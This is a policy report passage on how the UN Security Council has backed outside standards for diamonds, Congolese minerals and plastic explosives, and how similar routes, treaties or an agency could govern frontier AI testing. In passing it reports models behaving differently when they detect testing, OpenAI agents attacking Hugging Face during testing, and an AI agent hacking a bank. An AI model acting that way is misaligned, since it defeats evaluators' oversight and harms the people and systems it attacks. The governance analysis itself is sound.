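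Southern African producer countries met in Kimberley, South Africa, in May 2000 to work out a response. Other governments, diamond companies and campaigners joined the talks. In November 2002, governments adopted the Kimberley Process Certification Scheme in Interlaken, Switzerland, and launched it on 1 January 2003. The exporting government seals each parcel of rough diamonds in a tamper-resistant container and certifies that the stones have not financed rebels. The importing government turns away any parcel without a certificate. Companies added a voluntary system in which sellers state on invoices that the diamonds are conflict-free.

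On 28 January 2003, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1459 in a two-minute meeting. The resolution (reproduced in full in the United Nations' *Security Council Expresses Strong Support for ‘Kimberley Process’*, 2003) "strongly supports" the Kimberley Process scheme, welcomes the industry's self-regulation and "urges" all states to take part. It does not invoke Chapter VII and requires no one to act.

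Diamond companies had a stronger reason to comply than the Council's encouragement, because participating governments agreed not to allow trade in rough diamonds with countries outside the scheme. In a statement on ReliefWeb, Global Witness counted 64 participating governments in early 2003, including all five permanent members of the Council. An exporter in a country that stayed out would lose nearly all its legal buyers. National laws, such as the American Clean Diamond Trade Act of 2003, then required traders to have the certificate.

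The wars in Angola and Sierra Leone both ended in 2002, before the scheme began, so it did not end them. It may have made later wars harder to finance, but it has performed poorly in several respects since then.

One problem is that the scheme counts diamonds as conflict diamonds only if rebels or their allies use them to fight a legitimate government. In 2008, Zimbabwe's army killed more than 200 people while taking control of the Marange diamond fields, but the soldiers were working for the government, so the stones fell outside the definition. Participants restricted exports from Marange for a time and then agreed in November 2011 to let them resume. Global Witness, which had helped create the scheme, left it the following month.

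Participants also decide by consensus, so a government can block action against itself or an ally. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, participants could not agree whether Russian diamonds were a problem, and the G7 countries imposed their own ban from January 2024. Certificates can also be wrong, because they record what an official believes about a parcel. After rebels seized power in the Central African Republic, the scheme suspended the country in 2013, but smugglers could still take its diamonds to a neighbouring country and get valid certificates there.

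### Minerals from the Congo

Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo made money from tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold. By 2010 the Council had frozen the assets of several companies that bought these minerals, including two gold traders, according to LBMA (2010), the London gold market's trade association. But electronics companies that wanted to avoid financing militias had little guidance on how to do so.

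The Council asked the UN experts who monitored its Congo sanctions to write guidance for companies. They worked alongside the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, which was preparing similar guidance. OECD documents show that companies, campaigners, the UN and eleven African countries took part in the OECD's work. The experts told companies to set up internal controls, look for risks among their suppliers, respond to what they found, arrange independent audits and publish the results.

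On 29 November 2010, the Council unanimously adopted resolution 1952. The United Nations' *Note by the Chair* explains that the resolution "called upon" states to urge importers and manufacturers to apply the experts' guidelines or equivalent ones. This is very weak language for an operative paragraph, since it only asks states to make a request of companies. But another paragraph gave companies a reason to pay attention, because the Council decided that its sanctions committee should consider whether a company had exercised due diligence consistent with those guidelines, according to the summary of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 1952 (2010)*.

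The guidelines therefore remained voluntary, but ignoring them became risky. A trader accused of buying gold from a militia could defend itself by producing its audits, but it would have little defense if it had never asked where its gold came from.

### Plastic explosives

On 21 December 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing all 259 people on board and 11 on the ground. The bombers had hidden Semtex, a plastic explosive made in Czechoslovakia, in a radio cassette player. Plastic explosives have legitimate uses in mining and construction, but they are easy to mould and give off so little vapour that airport equipment at the time could hardly detect them.

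The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air transport, began work within weeks. A group of specialists met in March 1989 and concluded that manufacturers could make the explosives detectable by adding a chemical. The UN Security Council added its support in June with *Security Council resolution 635 (1989)*, which urges ICAO to intensify its work on an international system for marking explosives. It also urges all states, "in particular the producers", to research ways of making explosives easier to detect. All fifteen Council members voted for the resolution, but the Council again imposed no binding requirements.

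Britain, where the bomb had exploded, and Czechoslovakia, which made the explosive, jointly proposed a treaty that autumn. Governments adopted the Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives on 1 March 1991, less than 27 months after Lockerbie. In a review for ICAO, *Preliminary Report of the Rapporteur of the Legal Committee*, Piera Valdés (2025) calls this the fastest treaty the agency has produced and attributes much of the speed to political pressure. The Council's resolution was only part of that pressure. A second airliner, UTA Flight 772, blew up over the Sahara in September 1989, and the General Assembly passed a similar resolution that December.

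The convention entered into force on 21 June 1998, more than seven years after governments adopted it. It needed 35 ratifications, including at least five from states where the explosives were made. This condition delayed the treaty but prevented it from taking effect only among countries that had nothing to regulate.

ICAO's *Convention on the Marking of Plastic Explosives for the Purpose of Detection* (1991) requires each party to prohibit and prevent the manufacture of unmarked plastic explosives on its territory and to stop them from crossing its borders. Manufacturers must therefore mark their products to comply with national law. A technical annex lists the permitted marking chemicals and the minimum concentration of each. Civilian owners had three years to use up, mark or destroy existing stocks, while armed forces and police had fifteen.

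The annex is easy to update. A change takes effect unless at least five parties object within 90 days, and in 2005 governments used this procedure to raise the minimum concentration of one chemical tenfold. Changing the treaty's main text is much harder. During the negotiations, several governments wanted to cover other explosives, but the United States, the Soviet Union and others refused because it would have slowed the work. Terrorists have since turned increasingly to homemade bombs, which a marking rule for factory products cannot cover. ICAO's explosives commission has proposed no change to the annex since 2005.

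ICAO also has no power to inspect factories or stockpiles. Piera Valdés concludes that implementation is still limited, but the only figures he could find on national laws are weak evidence for this. They are from 2000, when about 50 states had passed legislation to carry out the aviation security treaties, and they do not single out this convention. ICAO's *Convention sur le marquage des explosifs plastiques et en feuilles* lists 156 parties, and Iran joined in June 2026, according to ICAO's *Chronological List of Ratifications and Other Depositary Activities* (2026). Russia ratified only in 2007. China has accepted the convention for Hong Kong but not for the mainland, so the convention does not oblige mainland factories to mark explosives.

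### Comparing the cases

| | Who wrote the standard | Can outsiders see compliance? | The Council's words | Why companies comply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist finance | A club of governments | Partly, if evaluators can question officials and banks | "Strongly urges" | Fines at home and lost business abroad |
| Conflict diamonds | Governments, with industry and campaigners | They can see the certificate, but rarely the stone's origin | "Strongly supports" and "urges" | Most legal buyers refuse uncertified stones |
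| Congolese minerals | UN experts, alongside the OECD | Mainly through audits and published reports | "Called upon" states to urge companies | Due diligence counts when the Council considers sanctions |
| Plastic explosives | Governments and specialists, through ICAO | Yes, a laboratory can test a sample | "Urges" | National law bans the unmarked product |

The Council did not order states to adopt the outside standard in any of these cases. Its binding decisions covered narrower measures, such as freezing a named person's assets or banning one country's diamonds. The explosives standard became binding only because states turned it into a treaty.

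It is hard to tell how much the Council's encouragement achieved. The FATF had been publishing its blacklist for five years before resolution 1617, and the diamond scheme was already running when the Council praised it. Both would probably have survived without a resolution. The Council's support did more to answer the complaint that a club was imposing its rules on outsiders, since a unanimous vote included elected members from Africa, Asia and Latin America. In 1989 the Council acted before the standard existed and may have hastened it, though ICAO had already started work on it.

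The Sierra Leone embargo is a better model than resolution 1459 for making a standard binding. The Council prohibited a trade but exempted goods that carried a certificate. It didn't have to order dealers to obtain certificates, because they couldn't lawfully sell the goods abroad without them.

### Testing an AI model before release

Most governments and leading developers at least say that companies should test a frontier model before releasing it. If a testing standard existed, a Council resolution could refer to it the way resolution 1617 refers to the FATF's recommendations.

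#### Who would write it

Developers know the most about testing, but if they wrote the standard alone, they would be vouching for themselves, as diamond sellers do on their invoices. The FATF has a better arrangement, in which governments write the rules and consult the companies. The network of government AI testing institutes that nine countries and the European Union founded in 2024 could draft a common set of tests. The United States, one of the founders, objects to global governance but might accept a club without a UN secretariat.

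China does not belong to that network. But it voted for resolution 1617 before it was a full member of the FATF, which shows that it can support a club's standards without full membership. FATF standards were aimed at criminals and terrorists, however, while AI tests would apply to leading Chinese companies, so China would probably insist on helping to write the tests.

#### What outsiders could see

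Inspectors can test a sample of plastic explosive from a warehouse in a laboratory to see whether the maker marked it. Testing an AI model leaves no such trace in the product. A regulator in Brazil could check whether a developer had published a test report, and could buy access to the model and repeat some of the tests. It could not see how the model behaved without its safeguards, or whether the company had run a test ten times and reported only the best result. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, so even an honest report may be misleading.

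The regulator also could not easily tell whether the model on sale was the one in the report, since a company can alter a model on its own servers at any time. An independent tester could record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, and an inspector could later compare it with the version in use. A match would prove that the two were identical, but not that the test was any good.

As with the diamond scheme, a weak test could do harm by reassuring people if buyers and governments come to accept a certificate marked "tested" without asking who did the testing and what they looked for. The standard should therefore require that independent evaluators have access to the model without its safeguards.

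#### Whether the Council would order or urge

A first resolution would almost certainly urge states to apply the standard rather than require them to. It might read: "*Strongly urges* all States to require developers to test frontier AI models before release, in accordance with the common standard." This request would be more useful if the Council had also ordered states to prevent AI models from helping to make biological weapons. The standard would then indicate what a reasonable government should do to obey the order, much as the FATF's recommendations did for resolution 1373.

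The Council could go slightly further by drawing on Resolution 1952. It could decide that when a sanctions committee considers listing a company whose model had helped a terrorist group, the committee should consider whether the company had applied the standard. This would matter only in rare cases, but it would give every developer a reason to keep its test records.

The AI equivalent of the Sierra Leone embargo would be much stronger. The Council would order all states to keep frontier models off their markets unless an approved tester had certified them. That would in effect create a licensing system for the whole industry, and the United States or China could veto it.

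#### Why developers would comply

Marking an explosive costs little and does not make it less useful for mining, but testing an AI model can take weeks, and a company may not want to delay its release while a rival prepares its own. A rule that applied to all developers would remove much of the disadvantage of testing first, so some companies might prefer it to a voluntary promise that their competitors could ignore.

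Governments could also copy the diamond scheme's trade rule and let their cloud companies, public agencies and app stores use only models from countries that enforce the standard. But the rule could easily put more pressure on members than on outsiders. The diamond rule worked because nearly all the major producing and trading countries joined at the start, which left outsiders with few customers. If the United States and China stayed out of an AI scheme, its members would be refusing most of the best models, and their own businesses would soon ask them to drop the rule.

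A blacklist of countries with poor testing laws would have a similar weakness. It might discourage a small state from using lax rules to attract developers, as Nauru once did with banks, but it would do little about the United States, which kept its place in world finance despite its bad rating in 2016.

The explosives convention shows that a successful standard can fail to cover a danger as that danger changes. An AI rule that applied only when a company released a model would not cover internal models, such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The drafters could require testing before a company gives any new frontier model access to outside networks, even if only its own staff will use it. They could put the tests in an annex whose amendments take effect unless several governments object.

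## Could a new treaty do the work instead?

The rule on marking plastic explosives became binding because governments put it into a treaty, and they could do the same with AI safety rules. No permanent member of the Security Council could veto such a treaty. But each state would decide whether to join, and the United States and China might both stay out.

### How governments make a treaty

A treaty usually starts with a mandate, which is a decision by a group of governments to negotiate. At the UN, the General Assembly can give one by creating a negotiating committee, describing what the treaty should cover and setting a deadline. The description matters because if a mandate for an AI treaty mentioned only "AI products", delegates who wanted to cover models still in testing would have to reopen the argument over scope later.

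The Assembly can adopt a mandate over the objections of powerful states. In November 2023, African governments proposed starting work on a UN tax convention. The United Nations' *Second Committee Approves Nine Draft Resolutions* summarises their draft, which the Assembly's economic committee approved by 125 votes to 48, with the United States, Britain and the European Union's members opposed. The United Nations' *Concluding Its Session, Second Committee Approves 4 Resolutions, 2 Decisions* reports that a follow-up a year later also received 125 votes. American delegates walked out of the negotiations in February 2025, and the other governments continued without them.

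Negotiators work through a draft, putting brackets around the wording they dispute. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, two-thirds of the states at a conference can adopt the final text unless they choose a different rule. Many negotiating bodies choose consensus, which lets a single government block the text.

Adopting a treaty settles its wording but does not bind any state. A state that signs must not defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify, but it does not yet have to carry out the treaty's duties. Ratification can fail even when a government wants it. An American president needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a formal treaty, and in 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which President Bill Clinton had been the first leader to sign. A state may also exclude a particular duty by attaching a reservation,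 if the treaty allows it. China, for example, might accept a duty to report incidents but refuse foreign inspections.

Finally, the treaty enters into force once it meets the conditions set in its text. The test-ban treaty requires ratification by 44 named states, and thirty years after its adoption it is still not in force because several of them have not ratified it. The drafters of an AI treaty would have to decide whether to require ratification by the United States and China before it takes effect. If they did, either country could delay the treaty indefinitely. Without that requirement, the treaty could enter into force quickly, but among countries with few frontier developers.

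### A narrow ban, a framework or a small group

The simplest kind of treaty on a dangerous technology is a narrow ban. In 1995, governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The ban took effect in 1998. Governments found the ban relatively easy to accept because their armies had other weapons and could keep using lasers to aim them.

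The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme for years after joining. A short treaty based on Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to make biological weapons would have the same weakness.

The climate convention is the main example of a framework convention, which leaves the difficult limits to later protocols. The General Assembly set up a negotiating committee in December 1990, a few months after the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first scientific assessment.

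| Agreement | Adopted | In force | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Framework Convention on Climate Change | May 1992 | March 1994 | A common aim, national reports and annual conferences |
| Kyoto Protocol | December 1997 | February 2005 | Binding emission limits for industrialised countries |
| Paris Agreement | December 2015 | November 2016 | A duty on every party to set and update its own target |

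It therefore took more than fourteen years to get from the mandate to the first binding limits. Much of the delay arose because the Kyoto Protocol could not take effect until industrialised countries with at least 55 per cent of that group's 1990 emissions had ratified it. After the United States refused, the protocol needed Russia's ratification, and Russia used this to bargain with the European Union. Canada later withdrew when it was far from meeting its limit.

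The Paris Agreement attracted almost every country because it requires parties to submit a climate target but doesn't legally require them to achieve it. Even so, Trump has taken the United States out of it twice, and in January 2026 he announced that the country would also leave the 1992 UN climate convention.

The ozone agreements were much faster. Governments adopted a framework convention in March 1985 and the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The protocol, which limited chemicals that damage the ozone layer, took effect in January 1989. Only a few companies made most of these chemicals, and substitutes were being developed. Parties also restricted trade with countries that had not joined, and they could tighten the limits without ratifying a new treaty.

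Like ozone-depleting chemicals, frontier AI has few producers, which should make a protocol easier to enforce. But chemical companies could sell a substitute, while AI developers have no comparable substitute for a more capable model. A framework convention on AI could avoid some of the delay that occurred with climate if governments negotiated its first protocol at the same time. The tax negotiators are trying this, with a framework convention and two protocols due together in 2027.

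The remaining design is an agreement among a small group that others can join. In 2001 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened a convention on cybercrime for signature in Budapest. The United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa helped write it. Dozens of countries from other regions joined later, partly because members help each other obtain electronic evidence. Russia never joined and instead led a campaign for a UN treaty.

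### The proposals of 2026

At the General Assembly on 26 September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, asked governments to "explore all options, including the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards" (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). He did not present a draft, but he wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He also thought a new international institution might be necessary.

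Balakrishnan thought it was "too late to call for a halt" because of the rivalry between the superpowers and the money developers stand to make. He compared safeguards to traffic lights, which drivers in every country understand the same way. Garekar reports that the Turkish president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, also asked for a common international legal framework in his speech to the Assembly.

At a summit on AI safety in Barbados that November, António Guterres urged UN members to establish by 2027 a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to The Brussels Times. The framework would include common safety measures, coordinated testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of frontier models, according to UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules*.

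In the published accounts, Guterres did not say that the framework should be a treaty. Governments could meet his deadline with a voluntary declaration, but it would be remarkably fast for a treaty to be negotiated, ratified and in force by the end of 2027. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that he is also about to leave office after ten years. His successor will have to decide how hard to pursue the idea.

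Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados, who hosted the summit, was more concerned with what a small country could do after an attack. Asked about an AI agent that hacked a Barbadian bank, she supported holding the company that built the model accountable and agreed that her government should be able to cut off access to a model urgently. A treaty could help with both, for instance by requiring the company's home country to enforce a Barbadian court's judgment against the company.

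#### A ban on superintelligence

Some people think testing and transparency are not enough. In June 2026, the American political scientist Francis Fukuyama called for a ban on superintelligence. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, had already published a draft international agreement that explains how a ban might work.

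The institute's draft would have the United States and China lead a coalition. Its members would prohibit training runs that used more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, about a twentieth of outside estimates for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. Smaller runs above a lower threshold could go ahead under monitoring. Members would keep large groups of AI chips in declared facilities so that inspectors could check how their owners used them. People could keep using existing AI systems.

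Limiting computing power makes sense because advanced training needs many specialised chips, which are easier to count than programmers or ideas. Any fixed limit would go out of date as training methods improved, so the draft also restricts research that could lead to superintelligence. The research restrictions would be much harder to verify, since a few people can develop a training method without a data centre, and they would limit scientific freedom far more than a rule on chips.

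The institute acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. The strongest case for it is that testing helps only if the tests can detect a dangerous model and the developer can still contain it. If superintelligence arrived suddenly, governments might have no later chance to strengthen a framework convention. Whether the ban is worthwhile depends largely on how likely one thinks a sudden arrival is. Balakrishnan's objection about feasibility would remain even if the danger were real, because the proposal depends on the two governments that are competing hardest.

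#### The Council of Europe's convention

Governments have already written one treaty about AI. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed that day, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025. The treaty needs five ratifications to take effect, including three from members of the Council of Europe, and it was still not in force in September 2025.

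The convention requires parties to assess and reduce the risks that AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. It does not set tests for dangerous capabilities or limit how developers train their models.

It also contains several broad exemptions:

- Parties do not have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law.
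- It does not cover national defence.
- It generally leaves out research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.
- For private companies, a party can choose between applying the convention's duties directly and taking "other appropriate measures".

The research exemption matters most for loss of control. OpenAI's agents were being tested when they attacked Hugging Face, so a government could argue that the convention did not apply to them. Another government could reply that the test had endangered people's privacy and therefore fell within the exception to that exemption.

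The exemptions helped attract governments that might otherwise have refused to sign. The Biden administration signed the convention for the United States, and the Trump administration seems very unlikely to ask the Senate to approve it. The convention is more useful as a source of tested wording, for instance on risk assessment, than as a restraint on leading developers.

### What the General Assembly has built

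The UN General Assembly has created two bodies that could do preparatory work for a treaty, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It adopted their *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) on 26 August 2025, by consensus according to the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025). Both bodies deal only with non-military AI.

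The consensus did not last. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the Egyptian outlet Shorouk News. The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel a major overreach of the UN's mandate and objected to how the UN chose the members. Guterres said they came from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review. American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the appointments, as did China and Russia.

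Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair the panel, which published a preliminary report on 1 July. According to a press release quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), the report found that governments need scientific evidence to regulate AI but may lose the chance to act if they wait until the evidence is clear.

That finding supports a framework convention over a detailed treaty, because governments could start cooperating now and add limits as evidence accumulated. It also supports the case for a ban, whose advocates would rather act before the evidence is complete. The panel can't recommend either course, since its reports are supposed to inform policy without prescribing it.

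The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. According to UA.News, Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never joined discussions on the subject before. A second meeting is due in 2027. The Dialogue cannot negotiate a treaty under its current terms, but governments could use it to find out who would support a mandate.

#### The Russian draft

On 24 November 2026, the Assembly's economic committee approved a Russian draft resolution on AI, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. The vote was 79 to 57 with 47 abstentions, according to a UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian accounts give 42 abstentions.

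The draft supports the panel and the Dialogue and affirms that the UN has a central role in discussing AI. According to *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, the draft also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and calls for wider access for developing countries. The draft would not create a negotiating committee or require any government to regulate developers.

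The Russian site 72news reports that Brazil, China and India voted in favour. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, thought the draft would prejudge a separate UN process on digital policy, and Canada described its objections as mainly procedural. Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secure funding to attend the next Dialogue.

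A country could oppose this draft and still want binding rules for AI. Norway voted against it, but two months earlier Norway and Finland had led a call, joined by more than 20 countries, for binding government oversight of frontier AI. A treaty would need support both from the countries that want strict safety rules, many of which opposed the draft, and from developing countries, many of which supported it.

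Renata Dwan, who helped negotiate the UN's 2024 Global Digital Compact and now works at the UN Foundation, told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg that some developing countries suspected during those talks that "safety" was a pretext for keeping AI from them, much as nuclear rules had kept nuclear technology from them. She sees more agreement on safety now. A treaty that combined testing duties with money for local testing and access to models would probably win more votes from developing countries than one that only imposed restrictions. Guterres proposed a fund of this kind in Barbados.

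The full Assembly was due to consider the Russian draft in December, and no vote had been reported by 3 December. The Assembly usually adopts the draft resolutions that the committee recommends. In 2024, it adopted all 39, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Second Committee Reports by Adopting 39 Resolutions*.

A narrow vote can still lead to a treaty. In December 2019, the UN General Assembly voted 79 to 60, with 33 abstentions, for a Russian-led resolution to begin drafting a cybercrime convention. The United States and the European Union opposed the resolution but took part in the negotiations, partly to limit the harm they feared the convention would do to human rights. The Assembly adopted the convention by consensus five years later. Unlike the AI draft, however, the 2019 resolution set up a drafting committee.

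### Autonomous weapons

For over a decade, governments have discussed weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves, but they have not agreed on a treaty. Dwan traces the subject to a 2013 report by Christof Heyns, a UN human rights investigator. In 2014, governments took it up in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the same treaty that contains the ban on blinding lasers.

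Governments set up a group of experts, which in 2019 agreed on eleven voluntary guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use autonomous weapons. In 2023 governments asked the group to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for a major conference in November 2026. Guterres wanted a binding treaty by 2026.

The November conference did not begin treaty negotiations. 72news reports that governments put off the discussion until 2028, and Dwan and Goldberg describe the outcome as a setback for a binding treaty.

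The consensus rule explains much of this. Any party can block a negotiating mandate, and Russia's UN ambassador had already said that his country saw no reason for further limits on military AI. Governments also disagree about how to define the weapons a treaty would cover. Missile defence systems act faster than a person can, and many armies would refuse to give them up. Those armies will oppose any treaty that covers such systems, but a treaty limited to weapons that no human could ever switch off may prohibit nothing that anyone plans to build.

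The United States has also become less willing to accept even voluntary texts. In 2024 it supported an Assembly resolution on military AI, but in 2025 it voted against a similar one, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. Its delegation warned of a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

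The United Nations reports that an Assembly committee also voted 118 to 9 that autumn for a draft resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems. France, Russia and the United States were among the nine opponents, although the United States had agreed with China a year earlier that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers may accept a principle among themselves and still refuse to let other states turn it into a rule.

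Supporters of a treaty could leave the Geneva talks and negotiate elsewhere by majority vote. They would almost certainly get a stronger text, but without some of the countries developing the weapons.

AI safety rules would be easier to negotiate in one respect, because they could apply to companies and exempt armed forces. But the same frontier model can help a company write software and help an army plan an attack. If a treaty exempted every model with a military use, a developer could avoid its duties by signing a defence contract. A better exemption would cover only what an army does with a model, so the developer would still have to test and contain it.

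### Cyberspace

In 2015, a UN group of experts from 20 countries agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. For example, states should not damage another country's critical infrastructure or attack its computer emergency teams, and they should help a country under attack when it asks. The General Assembly asked all members to be guided by these norms, but the norms remained voluntary.

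The governments kept them voluntary on purpose. The United States and its allies argued that existing international law already applied to computer networks, and that a new treaty would be slow to write and hard to verify. Many also feared that authoritarian governments would use a treaty to justify censorship. Russia wanted binding rules, and in October 2025 the Russian Foreign Ministry (2025) repeated its call for a comprehensive legal framework.

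The two sides could agree on the norms because neither had to give up its position on a treaty. In July 2025, the governments in a UN working group also agreed to set up a permanent forum for further talks on the subject. Russia supported the forum and hopes to discuss binding law there, while Western governments would rather use it to put the existing norms into practice.

The norms have had some value, because a government that accuses another of attacking a power grid can point to a standard that both have accepted. But Russia was among the countries that agreed in 2015 to protect critical infrastructure, and that December hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 people in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military officers over the attack, and Russia denied the accusation.

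A state that acts through an unidentified hacker can often avoid blame. Governments would also struggle to establish who was responsible for an escaped AI agent. It would be easier to tell who had broken a duty to test models, because a regulator knows which companies train them. Testing is therefore a better subject for a treaty than a general promise not to cause harm with AI.

### Would a treaty without the United States or China work?

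If every country except the United States ratified a limit on training, OpenAI could still exceed that limit in Texas. The treaty might even increase the danger if it slowed careful developers in member countries while others continued.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is a discouraging precedent for an AI treaty. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, and it entered into force in January 2021. No state with nuclear weapons has joined, and none has given them up because of it. The United States and China see frontier AI as vital to their power, so they may likewise ignore an AI treaty written by other states.

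The 1997 convention against landmines offers a better case for going ahead without the major powers. The United States, Russia and China all stayed out, but the legal trade in mines almost disappeared, and for years the United States restricted its own use of them. But Russia has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved to leave the convention because they feared a Russian attack. The treaty changed behaviour most where mines were not very useful, and some members' commitment weakened when a rival outside the treaty seemed dangerous.

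AI differs from both kinds of weapon because its makers want to sell it to the public around the world. Member states could close their markets to models that have not passed a common test, as advocates of middle-power cooperation propose. A treaty would make that policy more durable, since a government that exempted an American company would break its promise to the other members.

A treaty could also reach some of the research and equipment behind frontier models by including countries other than the two leading powers, such as the Netherlands, South Korea and Britain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, South Korean companies make much of the memory that AI chips use, and Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

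But using that power to stop American training runs would start a serious dispute with the United States, which supplies some of the parts in ASML's machines and protects all three countries militarily. These governments might agree to inspect laboratories on their own territory, but they are very unlikely to cut off American developers. China is already working hard to replace foreign chip equipment, and a cut-off would give it another reason to do so.

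A treaty without either power would therefore affect how companies sell frontier AI more than how they train it. That could still prevent harm. If Brazil, Japan and the European Union required tests of whether a model would help someone make biological weapons, an American developer would probably add the necessary safeguards everywhere it sold the model, because maintaining two versions costs money. The treaty would do much less about a model that escaped during internal testing, before it went on sale.

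A new treaty could also provide a text for the United States or China to join later, perhaps after a change of president or a serious accident. Governments would lose years if they started negotiating only then. Writing the text without those two countries carries some risk, because they may refuse rules they did not help draft. Inviting both as observers would reduce that risk without giving either a veto.

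The drafters could also start different duties at different times. Testing before sale, incident reports and help for poorer countries could apply once, say, thirty states had ratified. Limits on training could wait until both the United States and China had joined, so that no member had to restrain its developers while the two leading countries trained without limits. Each might then wait for the other to ratify first, but they could avoid this by depositing their ratifications on the same day, after agreeing on how to check each other's data centres.

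## Could an AI agency set binding rules or report breaches to the Council?

Governments that agreed to check each other's data centres would need inspectors and somebody to receive their reports. On 21 September 2026, Norway and Finland asked UN members to consider creating an international institution for frontier AI that could help with this.

A treaty could let an AI agency adopt rules that bind every member state that does not opt out, as international bodies already do for aviation and infectious disease. It could also let the agency formally report to the Security Council that a state has broken its obligations. These reports are called referrals, and the IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites, can already make them.

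### What Norway and Finland asked for

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched their appeal two days before the company heads spoke to the Council. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) contains the full text, which makes these requests:

- Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
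- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region can use scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed".

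The Finnish page lists 22 signatories, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland has two, its president and its prime minister. The countries include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but none of the Council's five permanent members. The appeal is not binding and does not specify any thresholds (Hindustan Times, 2026).

The appeal's text mentions neither binding standards nor inspectors, so an office that published guidance and trained national officials might satisfy it. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* goes further than the text, describing an institution that would set binding standards and carry out checks itself. Støre also seems to want more than guidance and training, since he compared the institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international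 body to oversee AI development* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) reports that António Guterres welcomed the appeal on the day it appeared.

The power to call states to a meeting would be new for AI. Suppose governments had agreed that one threshold was the ability to break into well-defended computer networks without human direction. If a new model reached it, the developer or the government institute that tested the model would tell the agency, which would call a meeting within days. Governments could hear the evidence and decide whether to ask the developer to delay the release while hospitals and power companies fixed the weaknesses the model could exploit.

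The Security Council can already meet whenever a member asks, but such a request often sounds like an accusation. An automatic trigger would avoid this if governments agreed on who decides that a model has crossed a threshold. Companies currently set their own thresholds, and a developer that wants to release a model has a reason to conclude that it is just below the threshold. The UN's scientific panel is more independent, and according to the Center on International Cooperation, it examined the Hugging Face attack as the General Assembly opened. But the panel has no right to test a company's unreleased models.

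### Rules that bind unless a state opts out

ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, can change the duties of almost every government without a new treaty. Its powers come from the 1944 Chicago Convention, and it uses this procedure:

1. A council of states, which the whole membership elects, adopts a standard by a two-thirds vote.
2. The standard takes effect after at least three months unless a majority of all member states register their disapproval.
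3. A state that cannot or will not follow the standard must notify ICAO of the difference. If the council has amended an existing standard, the state has 60 days from the amendment's adoption to do so. ICAO then informs the other members.

In March 2002, six months after the September 11 attacks, ICAO's council adopted a rule requiring large passenger aircraft to have cockpit doors that could resist intruders and small-arms fire. The rule applied from November 2003. Governments would have struggled to negotiate and ratify a treaty in that time.

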